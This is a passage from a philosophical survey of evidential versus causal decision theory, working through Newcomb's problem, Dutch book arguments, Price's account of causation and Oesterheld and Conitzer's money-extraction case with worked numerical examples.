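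On a more radical view, a deliberating agent has no credences about her own acts. Isaac Levi, for instance, thought that she could not predict her choice while she was still making it. A common argument for this view appeals to betting. If someone offered her a large bet that she will one-box, the bet would give her a reason to one-box, so the odds she accepted would not measure an independent opinion. This shows that such bets measure her credence poorly, but she might still have one.

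The view also requires giving up part of the rest of the calculation. If the agent is 50 percent confident that the box contains the million, and her credence in the million is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, then her credence in one-boxing must be 0.5. To avoid having that credence, she must give up one of the other three. If she gives up her unconditional credence in the million, CDT can still recommend two-boxing, which yields $1,000 more whatever the box contains. But CDT can't rank the cities for the man who meets Death in Damascus without similar credences, because its ranking depends on how likely Death is to be in each city. EDT needs only the two conditional credences, which a theorist could treat as basic.

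A settled past doesn't make deliberation pointless either. Michael Dummett argued that an agent who believes her choice is determined still has to make it, because she doesn't know which act she will perform and believes she will perform whichever one she decides on. Stern relies on this argument when he says that someone facing a perfect predictor has a real decision to make.

### Experiments on choice as intervention

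Psychologists have asked whether people treat their choices as interventions. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) proposed that people decide by imagining an intervention in a simplified causal model. On this theory, people do not treat an act they have chosen as evidence of its usual causes.

Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009) reports four experiments that support the theory. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind the statistical relation between acts and outcomes, rather than on the statistical relation itself. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly. The paper also discusses exceptions, such as self-deception, in which people draw faulty causal inferences from their own choices.

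Saito and Shimazaki, in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, test a stricter prediction, that people base these inferences on the structure of a causal model and disregard its numbers. In their first experiment, they varied the base rate and asked participants to judge probabilities given a deliberately chosen act, given an intervention, and given an observation.

The 2009 results are evidence against the idea that people naively follow whatever correlation they are shown. They are less useful for deciding between EDT and CDT, because followers of either theory could produce them. A follower of EDT who thinks her deliberate choice is uncorrelated with a hidden cause will also ignore the statistics and attend to the causal structure. To distinguish between the theories, an experimenter would have to convince participants that the correlation persists among people who deliberate just as they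 do.

The experiments also concern what people believe about their choices, and those beliefs could be false. Researchers could test them by telling people about a hidden cause, letting them deliberate, and checking whether those who have it still choose differently from those who don't. If they did, participants who treated their choices as interventions would be making a factual mistake. But even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show how someone who knew its result ought to choose.

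### The question that remains

For ordinary cases with a common cause, Glymour and Meek have turned a good part of the dispute into a factual question. Researchers could investigate whether a lesion still influences people who know about it and think carefully. If it doesn't, an agent who knows this will smoke on either theory.

Whether choosing is an intervention matters much more to a follower of EDT than to a follower of CDT. If she learns that she is intervening in Newcomb's problem, she switches from one box to two. A follower of CDT who learns that he is not intervening still takes both, because in Lewis's formula the value of each act depends on what it would bring about given what is already in the box. His choice never depended on believing that he was an exception to the predictor's record. Glymour and Meek's diagnosis therefore fits some causal decision theorists, such as those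 who build interventions into their formula, but not Lewis.

So even when everyone agrees that the agent is not intervening, they can still disagree about whether a correlation that will survive her choice, but that her choice does not produce, is a reason to act. This question is normative, and no further fact about how choices come about would settle it.

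## Justifying the probabilities each theory uses

In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the million is in the box is 0.99 given that the agent one-boxes, and 0.5 on the causal supposition that she does. Followers of EDT and CDT can agree on both figures but, on the normative reading, disagree about which should guide her choice. She needs reasons to accept each figure, and those reasons might also show which one she should act on.

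### Learning and conditional probability

The usual case for conditional probabilities is that they tell a person how to learn. The rule is called conditionalisation. If she learns E and nothing else, her new credence in any proposition X should be her old credence in X given E:

P_new(X) = P_old(X | E)

Fusco says that many arguments support this rule. Several are coherence arguments, which aim to show that planning to learn in any other way is self-defeating. The best known uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens.

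Suppose an observer watches a stranger play Newcomb's game. He is 50 percent confident that she will one-box, and he trusts the predictor to be right 99 percent of the time. He plans to stay 50 percent confident of the million even if he sees her one-box. A bookmaker who knows this plan offers him two bets before she chooses:

- For $99, he can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the million is there. He gets his $99 back if she two-boxes.
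- He can bet $24.50 at even odds that she will one-box.

Both bets are fair by his credences. If she two-boxes, he gets his refund and loses $24.50 on the second bet. If she one-boxes, he wins $24.50 on the second bet, but he now thinks the ticket is worth only $50. He sells it back to the bookmaker at that price and loses $49 on it. He therefore loses $24.50 overall whichever act he sees. Had he planned to conditionalise, he would have refused to sell the ticket for less than $99.

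Another argument for conditionalising is that the observer expects it to make his credence more accurate. We can measure the error of a credence that the million is there by its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the million is there and 0 if it isn't. In the cases where the stranger one-boxes, the observer expects an average error of 0.0099 from a credence of 0.99, which he reaches by conditionalising, and 0.25 from a credence of 0.5.

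Followers of CDT can accept both arguments. They agree that someone who sees a player one-box should become 99 percent confident that the box contains the million, even if the player is herself. The arguments are about what to believe after observing an event, and an agent who is still choosing has not yet observed her act.

### Is supposing an act like learning of it?

Fusco describes the connection between EDT and learning in two steps. The first is conditionalisation, and the second is that EDT values an act as if the agent had just learned that she did it. Causal decision theorists typically accept the first step and deny the second. They hold that supposing an act in order to evaluate it is a different attitude from learning and follows different rules.

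Her example is owning a Rolex. Suppose 10 percent of people are rich, and half of the rich but only 1 percent of everyone else own one. Someone who doesn't know how wealthy she is and learns that she owns a Rolex should become about 85 percent confident that she is rich. But if she causes herself to own one by buying it, the expense makes her slightly less likely to be rich than before.

An evidentialist can reply that the buyer would learn, more specifically, that she had bought a Rolex without knowing how much money she had, which is much weaker evidence of wealth than finding one on her wrist. The example therefore counts against naive EDT, which conditions on too vague a description of the act. It leaves open whether an agent should value an act by conditioning on a full description of it.

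A more important difference is that a learner has to wait for evidence, while an agent can make the proposition true. Fusco thinks we should take seriously the idea that an agent can become more confident of any of her options at will, simply by starting to carry it out. As she does so, she should revise her other credences by a rule that Jeffrey proposed for cases where evidence falls short of certainty:

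P_new(X) = Σ P_new(Aᵢ) · P_old(X | Aᵢ)

Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. Yesterday a predictor left $10 in Hoboken if the forecast was that the woman would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if the forecast was that she would go. The woman is sure that the forecast is right, and from long habit she is 75 percent confident that she will stay. Staying therefore has a causal value of 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and going has a causal value of 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. The evidential values are $10 for staying and $15 for going.

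If the woman boards the bus anyway, she grows more confident that she will end up in Secaucus, and therefore that the money is there. When she is 40 percent confident of going, going and staying both have a causal value of $6. By the time she arrives, going is worth $15 and staying is worth nothing. On Skyrms's account of deliberation, she should move toward whichever act looks better at the moment, so she stays in Hoboken. EDT requires her to take the bus, and Fusco would permit it because going to Secaucus looks best once she is sure she is going.

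A follower of CDT thus revises her beliefs about the forecast using the same conditional probabilities as a follower of EDT. She uses them as she comes to believe that she is performing an act, whereas a follower of EDT uses them to evaluate every act before choosing. Fusco's version of CDT allows both theories to end in the same choice in Hoboken, but not in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing however confident the agent becomes that she is performing either act.

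The rule for learning from observations leads to EDT only with the further premise that an act is worth as much as the agent would expect to have once she knew she had done it. Followers of CDT reject this premise. They grant that a one-boxer expects more money than a two-boxer, but hold that an agent should compare what each act would add to a situation she can't change. The observer's bets are not evidence against their view, because he planned to hold the wrong beliefs after an observation and they have no such plan.

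### Where counterfactual probabilities come from

An agent can calculate a conditional probability by dividing one credence by another. She has no comparable formula for a counterfactual probability. As Fusco points out, there are many formal treatments of imaging, and it is an open question whether they are all equivalent. The agent can draw on a similarity ranking, on the chances, or on a causal model, and each requires an assumption:

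| Source | How she finds the probability of O if she did A | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between worlds | She looks at the worlds most like the actual one in which she does A | The ranking holds fixed whatever her act can't influence |
| Laws and chances | She averages the chances that O might have if she did A | Those chances exist, and she has no evidence that overrides them |
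| A causal model | She sets the act in the model and leaves its other causal relations alone | The model is right, and her choice works like a setting from outside |

The similarity ranking causes trouble if the laws of nature are deterministic. In an example Fusco takes from the philosopher Cian Dorr, someone did not blink a moment ago. If he had blinked, either the past or the laws would have been different, and it seems strange that either should depend on a blink. Gallow calls people who keep the whole distant past fixed "miracle-lovers", because they imagine a small violation of the actual laws just before the act. "Backtrackers" keep the laws and imagine slightly different microscopic conditions at the beginning of the universe.

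This choice can change CDT's advice. Hedden's version of the earlier bet on determinism keeps the same payoffs, but Q is now the claim that the laws of nature and the way the universe began guarantee that the agent takes bet A. Bet A wins $1 if Q is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B loses $1 if Q is false. It would win $10 if Q were true, but then she couldn't take it. She is almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

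For a backtracker, taking A would make Q true, so A is worth $1 and B is worth −$1. For a miracle-lover, it depends on what she expects to do. If she is in fact going to take B, then taking A instead would have required a miracle. Gallow argues that on Lewis's account of laws, the laws of that miraculous world would not entail her act, so Q would be false and she would lose $10. If her credence that she will take A is *a*, then:

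U(A) = *a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × (−10) = 11*a* − 10

U(B) = −1

She should take A if *a* is above 9/11 (about 82 percent) and B if it is lower. So two followers of CDT with the same credences about the actual world can give different advice because they rank merely possible worlds differently.

An agent who relies on chances needs a link between chance and belief. Lewis's Principal Principle provides one by requiring a rational person to match her credences to what she knows of the chances, unless she has what he called inadmissible evidence, such as a report from a reliable crystal ball. Price (2011) uses this exception to argue against Lewis's own decision theory in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*.

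In Price's example, an agent can bet for free on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, and a correct bet on tails pays $50. Based on the coin's chances, the expected value of betting on heads is $50 and of betting on tails is $25. But Satan truthfully tells her that when she bets, the coin lands tails about 99 percent of the time. Based on that evidence, the expected values are $1 for heads and $49.50 for tails. Lewis thought it an obvious blunder to ignore such evidence when forming beliefs. If she is also free not to bet, however, Satan's information is about what happens *given* that she bets, and CDT tells her to disregard what her act merely indicates. Price concludes that Lewis's view of chance conflicts with his view of choice.

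The conflict arises only for an agent who doubts that she will bet. If her credence that she will bet is *b*, and the coin behaves normally when she doesn't, her overall credence in heads is 0.01*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*). If she puts this into Lewis's formula, with "heads" and "tails" as the hypotheses, tails comes out ahead once *b* is above about 0.34. Most people would be more confident than that of accepting a free bet. Lewis's theory was also never meant to cover people who think they can foresee chance events.

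Experiments can support a causal model without any ranking of worlds. Suppose the predictor forecasts that 500 of 1,000 players will one-box. An experimenter then tosses a coin for each player to decide how many boxes they take. About half of the players assigned one box will find the million, and so will about half of those assigned two. This is good evidence for the figure of 0.5, provided that taking boxes at the experimenter's direction affects their contents the same way as taking them by choice.

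A follower of EDT can accept this result too. But she will add that the experimenter's coin doesn't determine her choice, so the record of people who chose for themselves is better evidence about her case. The experiment shows how much influence the act has, but not whether she should consider only that influence. Gallow states the causalist's answer as the principle that an agent should care only about features of the world that she may be in a position to influence. That principle justifies acting on the 0.5, but a follower of EDT denies it.

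### Whether "causal" and "counterfactual" name different theories

In 2023 Brian Hedden argued that this defence conflates CDT "properly so-called" with counterfactual decision theory, which he considers better. If he is right, the choice between EDT and CDT leaves out a third option. Gallow replies that Hedden's theory is by far the most popular form of CDT.

One of Hedden's cases involves overdetermination, where an outcome has a backup cause. An agent wants a window broken and doesn't care how. Someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it if she does nothing. If she throws her own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. The broken window has a value of 10 to her, and the effort of throwing has a value of −1. If she evaluates each act by what would happen if she did it, throwing is worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 10. If she counts only what her act would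 cause, throwing is worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 0, so she should throw, which is absurd.

Hedden grants that every existing version of CDT tells the agent not to throw, but objects that these versions abandon their guiding idea that acts should be judged by how likely they are to cause good results. Gallow answers by distinguishing token causation from causal influence. Token causation holds between particular events, as when this throw causes that breakage. It matters for blame, so if the agent throws, she owes someone a window. Causal influence concerns what depends on what. Whether the window breaks does not depend on whether she throws, so she has no control over it. Gallow takes CDT to be about influence and control, and concedes that Lewis and Skyrms sometimes carelessly described it in terms of effects.

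Hedden's other case involves an act that the agent values for its own sake. Before dinner she can take a walk or sit at home. She likes walks, and she prefers cake to jello, but the cook has already made the dessert. Going for a walk does not *cause* her to go for a walk, so Hedden suspects that a causal theory will ignore the walk's value. Suppose that the walk and the cake are worth 2 each and that she is 50 percent confident of cake. Lewis's formula gives:

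U(walk) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3

U(sit at home) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

The formula includes the walk's value because it evaluates each act together with each hypothesis. Hedden worries that the hypotheses might specify which act the agent performs, since her act doesn't causally depend on itself. If they did, she could not combine "I sit at home" with the hypothesis that she walks. Gallow points out that Lewis ruled this out by requiring every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every available act.

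The historical evidence also favours Gallow. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all stated or interpreted their theories in terms of what would happen if the agent did the act. Skyrms did not start from counterfactuals, but he accepted the counterfactual versions once he had defined the conditionals in his own way. They preferred the name "causal" partly to accommodate the different views of influence mentioned earlier. One real difference remains, because Hedden thinks that if there is no fact about what outcome an act would have, there is no fact about its chances either, while Lewis's formula requires those chances.

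Gallow's reply gives only limited help in justifying the figure of 0.5. The counterfactuals must hold the contents of the box fixed. Skyrms and the interventionists guarantee this by stipulating that everything outside the act's causal influence stays the same, so an agent who uses their method must already have causal beliefs. Lewis instead defined causal dependence in terms of counterfactuals, so an agent who uses his method must already know which counterfactuals are true. Translating between causal and counterfactual beliefs therefore gives the agent no independent check on either.

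### Price's proposal

Price offers a different account of what makes causal beliefs correct, under which the dispute over Newcomb's problem would not arise. He starts from Lewis's view that nothing deserves to be called chance unless knowing about it could guide a rational person's credences. Price suggests treating causation the same way. On this view, part of what it means for an outcome to depend causally on an act is that someone who knows about the dependence should have matching conditional credences in the outcome given the act. He considers these credences from the standpoint of the person deciding.

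In the standard Newcomb problem, someone deciding how many boxes to take should be 99 percent confident of getting the million given that she takes one box, and 1 percent confident given that she takes both. Price proposes that, because of this difference, the million depends causally on her choice, even though the predictor acted first. CDT then uses the same probabilities as EDT and recommends taking one box. Price models his proposal on Ned Hall's treatment of crystal balls. Lewis thought that a reliable crystal ball gives a person reason to ignore the chances, while Hall prefers to say that the chances themselves are unusual where there are crystal balls.

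Price also allows a more conservative version, in which causation keeps its ordinary meaning but stops being a good guide in a few strange cases. The agent should take one box on either version. In more realistic cases, such as medical ones, he agrees with causalists and argues that evidentialists should too. He uses the probabilities of a deliberating agent, who has a special attitude to her own acts, so they need not reflect every correlation that an onlooker would find in a population.

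Price raises the objection that this is a verbal trick, since changing the labels doesn't make an irrational act rational. If we redefine "cause" so that one-boxing causes the million to be there, a two-boxer can use another word for the old relation. She can say her choice doesn't "push" the contents of the box, and she cares only about what her choice pushes. Price's best response is to ask her why pushing should matter to someone making a decision. His own account defines causal dependence by its role in guiding choice, so it already explains why causal dependence matters to a decision. A two-boxer has to defend the connection between pushing and choice separately, for example by appealing to control, as Gallow does.

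A more serious objection is that the proposal makes causation depend on agents, yet an asteroid could kill the dinosaurs when nobody was around to deliberate. Price can reply that causal facts concern what a suitably placed agent *would* be entitled to believe, whether or not such an agent exists. He also sets aside the question of whether his account is about causation itself or only our concept of it. If it is about the concept, deliberation may explain why people think in causal terms even though it doesn't create causal relations.

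The harder problem is that people with different information have different conditional credences. The player's choice gives her evidence about what is in the opaque box, but it gives none to a friend who can see inside. If the player looks too, her choice stops being evidence for her. On the simplest version of Price's proposal, looking into the box would then end a causal relation between her choice and its contents. Price denies that his view leads to wholesale relativism, and says that one can make these probabilities objective in familiar ways. But if one does so by including every fact about the past, those facts include the contents of the box, and one-boxing no longer makes the million more likely. To keep recommending one-boxing, Price has to limit the evidence to what a deliberator could have, but causal relations do not ordinarily depend on what evidence a deliberator could have.

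### A Dutch book against CDT

The bets against the observer worked because he had one credence in the million given one-boxing and planned to adopt another after seeing someone one-box. A follower of CDT also uses one probability for the million in her beliefs and another in her choices. If a bookmaker could get her to bet at both, she might lose money in the same way. Some bets that followers of CDT accept lose only on average, but these bets together would lose in every case.

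In Death in Damascus, for example, the man is still choosing a city when he buys a ticket for $1 that pays out if he survives. Once he has chosen, he sells it back for one cent, so he loses 99 cents whether he lives or dies.

A more general version reverses the order, so that the agent bets before she decides and undoes the bet while deciding. It applies to any act that she might perform and whose causal and evidential values differ. Suppose that a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem is 50 percent confident that she will one-box. The bookmaker offers her this ticket for $20:

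- If she one-boxes and the million is there, she receives $50.
- If she one-boxes and the box is empty, she pays $50.
- If she two-boxes, the ticket is void.

Before she starts to choose, she values the ticket by her ordinary credences:

0.5 × (0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 50) = $24.50

She therefore buys it for $20. When she comes to choose, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for $10, so she has four acts to compare, since she can make either choice of boxes with or without selling the ticket. On the causal supposition that she one-boxes, the probability that the million is in the box is 0.5, so the ticket is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 = 0. If she two-boxes, the ticket is void. Selling it makes either choice $10 better, so she sells. Having paid $20 and received $10, she is $10 poorer whichever boxes she takes and whatever is in the box.

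The bookmaker needs only the two values of one-boxing and her credence that she will one-box, all of which she knows too. He doesn't need to know which act she will choose.

Foreseeing the second offer does not protect her if the bookmaker makes it available whether or not she holds a ticket. He pays her $10 to take the other side of the bet, so that she pays $50 if she one-boxes and finds the million, and receives $50 if she one-boxes and finds nothing. She knows she will accept this deal when she chooses between the boxes. From her earlier point of view, the ticket still adds $24.50 in expected value and costs $20, so she should buy it, and she again ends up $10 poorer.

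The agent makes no observation between the two offers. A defender of CDT may say that she still learns something, since a person who considers one-boxing takes it as given that she one-boxes. But considering an act is not the same as knowing that one will do it. If the agent did learn that she was one-boxing, she would become 99 percent confident of the million and want to keep the ticket.

A more promising reply is that CDT is a rule for choosing, not for forming beliefs. The agent never believes that the million would be only 50 percent likely once she had one-boxed. She sells because, on her view, selling adds $10 to whatever she would otherwise get, and the ticket's average payoff is zero when she holds the contents of the box fixed. This explains why she accepts each deal, but she still prefers a pair of deals that costs her $10 for nothing. Her defender has to argue that such a sure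 loss doesn't show that she is irrational. For example, the defender could say that she is answering a different question when she values the ticket later than when she valued it earlier, even though nothing in the world has changed.

### Unlikely acts and cosmic rays

The bookmaker's opportunity depends on the agent's being unsure what she will do. The most she will pay for a ticket on an act A is proportional to P(A) × |V(A) − U(A)|. For a ticket of the same size, with its payoffs adjusted so that it is worth nothing on the causal calculation, the amounts are:

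| Credence that she will one-box | Causal value of one-boxing | Most she will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $24.50 |
| 0.1 | $108,000 | $8.82 |
| 0.01 | $19,800 | $0.97 |
| 0 | $10,000 | $0 |

A follower of CDT who knows that she will two-box won't pay for a ticket that is void if she two-boxes, so nobody can exploit her belief that one-boxing would have left her $1,000 worse off. This is a large gap in the argument, because many followers of CDT are sure what they would do in Newcomb's problem. One reply is that CDT is supposed to advise everyone, including people who are still undecided, and that its advice to them leads to a sure loss.

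An agent can also be uncertain about her acts for a reason that protects her from a Dutch book. Suppose she intends to two-box but has a small chance of taking one box because her hand slips. If she acts as intended, she two-boxes and sells a ticket that is void in any case. If her hand slips, the sale may never happen, and she may still hold a ticket that can pay $50. She isn't certain to lose, so this isn't a Dutch book.

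An example with cosmic rays shows the same problem more clearly. An agent can go left, which is worth 0, or right, which is worth −10. She will almost certainly go left unless a cosmic ray damages her, which would send her right and cost her a further 1,000. On the causal calculation, choosing to go right is worth −10. On the evidential calculation, it is worth close to −1,010, because if she goes right, a ray has almost certainly hit her. As with Soares and Fallenstein's machine, the evidential figure seems wrong, since deciding to go right would not damage her.

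The bookmaker could try to exploit the difference by making it attractive to go right, for example with a ticket that costs 1 and pays 12 if she goes right undamaged. But then going right becomes her best act, so it is no longer a sign of damage. The two values then no longer differ enough for him to reverse the bet at a profit, so he has to use bets too small to change her mind. Suppose a ray has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting her. Before she decides, he sells her a ticket for one millionth of a unit that pays 2 if she is hit and goes right. It is worth two millionths to her, so she buys it. While she is deciding, he offers her a tenth of a millionth to take the other side. If she is sure that she would avoid going right by choosing left, she expects never to have to pay out on this second bet, so she accepts. The two bets cancel, and she is down nine tenths of a millionth.

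The loss is certain only if her acceptance still counts when a ray overrides her choice of direction, but in that case choosing left doesn't guarantee that she goes left. If she chooses left and accepts the offer, she has a one-in-a-million chance of having to pay 2. Her average loss from that risk is two millionths, while her gain is only a tenth of a millionth. A follower of CDT who treats her decision as the act, and the ray as something that may happen afterwards, will therefore refuse. The bookmaker succeeds against her only if she confuses her decision with her body's movement.

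Even where the Dutch book works, it shows at most that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree for every act she thinks she might perform, not that she should follow EDT. This requirement is weaker than the equation the triviality proof rules out, because it concerns one agent's expected utilities rather than the probability of a conditional for everyone. She could meet it by giving up counterfactuals or, as Price proposes, by revising them so that the million would be 99 percent likely if she took one box.

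## Comparing the theories by how their followers fare

If we can't use coherence arguments to choose between the conditional probability of 0.99 and the counterfactual probability of 0.5, perhaps we can choose by comparing results. In Newcomb's problem, people who act on the conditional probability usually leave with $1,000,000, and people who act on the counterfactual probability usually leave with $1,000. A decision theory is supposed to help people get what they want, so this looks like strong evidence for EDT.

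### Why one-boxers end up richer

Suppose 1,000 people play, half of them take one box, and the predictor is right about 99 percent of each half:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 495 people win $1,000,000 | 5 people win $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 5 people win $1,001,000 | 495 people win $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers can ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price turned this taunt into an argument. They reason that everyone can see in advance that one-boxing has the better average return, so a two-boxer knowingly takes the worse option.

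Causalists reply that this compares the wrong groups. Two-boxers won $1,000 more than one-boxers both among players whose box held the million and among players whose box was empty. One-boxers are richer because the predictor offered them more. On average they had $991,000 in front of them and left $1,000 behind, while two-boxers had $11,000 and took it all. *On Functional Decision Theory* accepts that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million, but still calls two-boxing rational.

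The table has the same structure as the hospital records in the HAART example. If we adjust for the contents of the box by giving both groups the same half-and-half mix of full and empty boxes, the averages become $500,000 for one-boxers and $501,000 for two-boxers. The raw averages are EDT's values and the adjusted averages are CDT's. The argument from riches therefore persuades only someone who already thinks the raw averages are the ones that matter. An evidentialist can say they matter because a player knows which row she is about to join but not which column she is in. A causalist will answer that the player doesn't need to know the column, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both.

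### Where the money comes from

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a predictor that could exist today. It sorts players into groups by facts such as their education, and uses data on how often people in each group take one box. In one of his examples, 80 percent of players belong to a group in which only 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent belong to a group in which 55 percent do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one. It is then right about 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers, which is far more accurate than EDT requires for one-boxing. With the usual prizes, the average winnings are:

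| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers do better overall only because more of them come from the smaller group. A player who knew her group and how the predictor treats it would learn nothing about the box from her own choice, so taking both boxes would also be the right choice under EDT. Neal therefore counts a case as a genuine Newcomb problem only if nothing a player knows about herself changes her confidence that the predictor is right, whichever act she supposes she will choose. He finds that predictors of this kind can at least approximately meet this condition if players don't know their group or know little about how people in each group choose.

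On these grounds, he rejects a story that Viger, Hefer and Viger told in favour of one-boxing. In a game show, a single parent takes one box and wins $1 million. A philosophy graduate student then takes both and wins $1,000. But the predictor had asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student, and she knew that such students nearly always take both boxes. She could therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box was empty, so one-boxing would have got her nothing.

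Neal concludes that taking both boxes is rational in all his realistic cases. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. If the simulation were conscious, a player could not tell whether she was the real player or the simulated one, whose choice determines what goes into the box. He argues that CDT then recommends taking only one box, so its followers would get rich too.

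His case for two-boxing rests on what readers find obvious once they see how the prediction works, not on anyone's winnings. A committed evidentialist can study the table, note that she doesn't know her group, and still take one box. But she has to accept the awkward consequence that she would take both boxes if she learned her group, whichever it was.

### Two boxes for sale

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT wins less than a follower of EDT but loses nothing. Expecting one theory to win everywhere is also unreasonable, because someone can always invent a problem that pays people for following a different theory. A loss that an agent could have avoided by walking away would be harder to excuse, and it would give other people a reason to put her in that situation.

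Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct such a case in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75 percent likely to be right.

A follower of EDT reasons that any box he buys has only a 25 percent chance of containing the money:

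V(buy a box) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

He keeps his dollar. A follower of CDT uses his credences about what the seller has already done. Let p₀ be his credence that she predicted no purchase, and p₁ and p₂ his credences that she predicted box 1 and box 2. Then:

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The three credences add up to one, so these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or higher. He therefore expects that box to contain at least $1.50, and expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. He buys it and receives 75 cents on average, so he loses 25 cents on average. Once he has paid, he too thinks that his box is worth only 75 cents.

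The causalist's reply about what the predictor offered is weaker here. Suppose that whenever the seller is wrong about a buyer, she had expected him to buy the other box. Every buyer then faces one full box and one empty box, and three times out of four he picks the empty one. A two-boxer takes all the money available to her, but this buyer would usually have done better by buying nothing. People who decline have usually passed up two full boxes, though, so a causalist can still say that declining was a mistake that left them $2 worse off.

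### Replies on behalf of CDT

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection a causalist might make that no one could predict a follower of CDT well enough. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. He values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more but receives about 95 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and, over about 2.2 million rounds, had won 61 percent more than it lost. A seller could also predict a deterministic computer program perfectly if she had its source code.

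The buyer could beat the seller by tossing a coin whose result she can't predict, which would earn him 50 cents on average if exactly one box is full. But CDT never strictly favours the toss, because choosing the box that looks better is worth at least as much to him as tossing. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing it would then lose him money, so a follower of CDT chooses a box without tossing.

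Requiring a ratifiable act doesn't help either. If the buyer is sure he will take one box, the other looks better, and if he is sure he will decline, both boxes look full. A more promising change is to let him use several probability distributions and judge each act by the lowest expected utility any of them gives it. He would then decline both boxes here and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But he would no longer maximise expected utility with a single set of credences, as every version of CDT considered so far requires.

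A causalist can also object that the 25-cent loss is only an average. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that the two camps disagree about the meaning of "expectation", so they extend the case to make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday. He knows he will buy one and that this will cost him 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He is certain to lose money, like the agent who bought the bookmaker's ticket and sold it back for less, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

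One defence is that an agent's perspective can reasonably change between two choices. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows CDT will pay to commit to one-boxing before the predictor scans her brain, but will take both boxes afterwards, because she can no longer influence their contents. An agent who follows EDT will likewise choose differently once she sees inside the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the prediction has already been made by Monday and the buyer learns nothing new about it before Tuesday.

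A follower of CDT could instead carry out whatever plan he would have committed to before his first decision. He would then refuse Monday's offer, because a plan to buy nothing beats paying 20 cents whatever the boxes contain. This repair avoids the certain loss, but he may still buy a box on Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction before Monday. The repair doesn't help if the sale is his only decision, and it lets a trivial earlier decision change what an agent should do later. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans her on Friday, and she chooses whether to take one box or two on Saturday. She should take one box because her first decision came before the scan, but she should take two if she never had to decide about the peppermint.

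Oesterheld and Conitzer call the original case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. The case is a serious problem for anyone who wants CDT to guide predictable agents, since the available repairs all change the theory. A similar complaint applies to EDT, so the case doesn't show that EDT is right.

### Paying for bad news

In a case from Isaacs and Levinstein, captors toss a fair coin to decide what to do with a prisoner called John. If it lands heads, they will free him, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. John doesn't know how it landed. The captors then do the following:

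1. They show him a light. It is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green.
2. If the light is red, they let him pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red too.
3. They erase his memory and repeat the procedure once.

John sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. Paying can't change how the coin landed, so under CDT he should keep his dollar, as he should under functional decision theory.

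EDT recommends paying. If he pays in neither round, a red light is good evidence of tails and his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays whenever he sees red, the red light is weaker evidence of torture, because this may be the second round and he may have rigged the device in the first, which would make the light uninformative.

The exact figures depend on how a person should reason when he might have the same experience twice, which philosophers dispute. On one view, paying makes no difference to John's probability of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by having a second coin decide which round's light is bright and which is dim, so that no experience can repeat. Suppose John sees a dim red light, which is equally likely in advance to belong to either round. The chances of a red light are:

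| | Round 1 | Round 2 if he doesn't pay | Round 2 if he pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 |
| Heads | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |

P(torture | red, doesn't pay) = (0.9 + 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.9

P(torture | red, pays) = (0.9 + 0.99) / (0.9 + 0.99 + 0.1 + 0.19) ≈ 0.867

Paying costs him at most $2 over the two rounds, so it is worthwhile on EDT if he values avoiding torture at more than about $60. Noticing his own desires beforehand would not change this, because the evidence comes from whether he actually pays. Requiring him to choose a ratifiable act probably would change it, but that requirement would be an addition to EDT.

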